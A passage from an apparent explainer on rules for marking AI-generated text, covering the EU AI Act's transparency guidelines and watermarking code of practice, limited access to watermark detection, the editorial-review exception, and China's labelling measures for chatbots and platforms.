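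| What the model did | Must the provider mark it? | Is a watermark likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar of a person's draft | No | Only if the corrections are extensive |
| Translated a person's text | No | Yes |
| Rewrote a person's draft in a new style and structure | Yes | Yes |
| Wrote a draft that a person then completely rewrote | Yes, the model's draft | Not in the final text |

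The legal test and the watermark therefore give different results for translation. Register also matters to the legal test, because the guidelines treat editing as substantive if it materially changes a text's "meaning, style or intent". A chatbot that turns rough notes into formal prose keeps the facts but changes the style, so its provider would probably have to mark the result.

The code of practice sets out a way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Those that don't sign have to demonstrate that their own methods are adequate. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes logging and fingerprinting (storing a compact code computed from each output) optional. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports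 that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, equates the threshold to about 150 words. Many registers, including chat messages, product reviews and social media posts, rarely reach that length, so a review without a watermark gives no reason to think that a person wrote it.

Few people can check for a mark now. According to another law firm, PLMJ, the code allows only specialists to use less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools. Freelance writers aren't among its examples, so McGraw probably couldn't have used it to defend herself. Even with access, she couldn't have cleared herself, because text from another company's model would carry no Claude watermark.

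Article 50(4) requires publishers and other organisations that use AI to disclose machine-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the guidelines as requiring a substantive review, and says that any material change by AI after the editor's approval cancels the exception. A newspaper can therefore publish a machine-drafted article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. The exception depends on who takes responsibility for the text, which is close to Schnell's idea of authorship. The duty does not cover a private writing sample like McGraw's.

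China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and machine-readable marks. Chatbots and writing services must put a notice or symbol at the beginning or end of a text, at a suitable point within it, or beside it on the screen. They must also record the text's machine origin in the metadata of any file they produce. Watermarks are encouraged but optional. A user can ask for text without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

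Chinese platforms must check the metadata of what users post. If it shows machine origin, they label the post as generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares that AI was involved, they label it as possibly generated. If there is neither but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the post as suspected. Pasted text loses its metadata, so platforms will often have to rely on the user's declaration or on traces. A platform that uses a detector to look for traces will put more "suspected" labels on posts by people who write in registers the detector mistakes for machine text.
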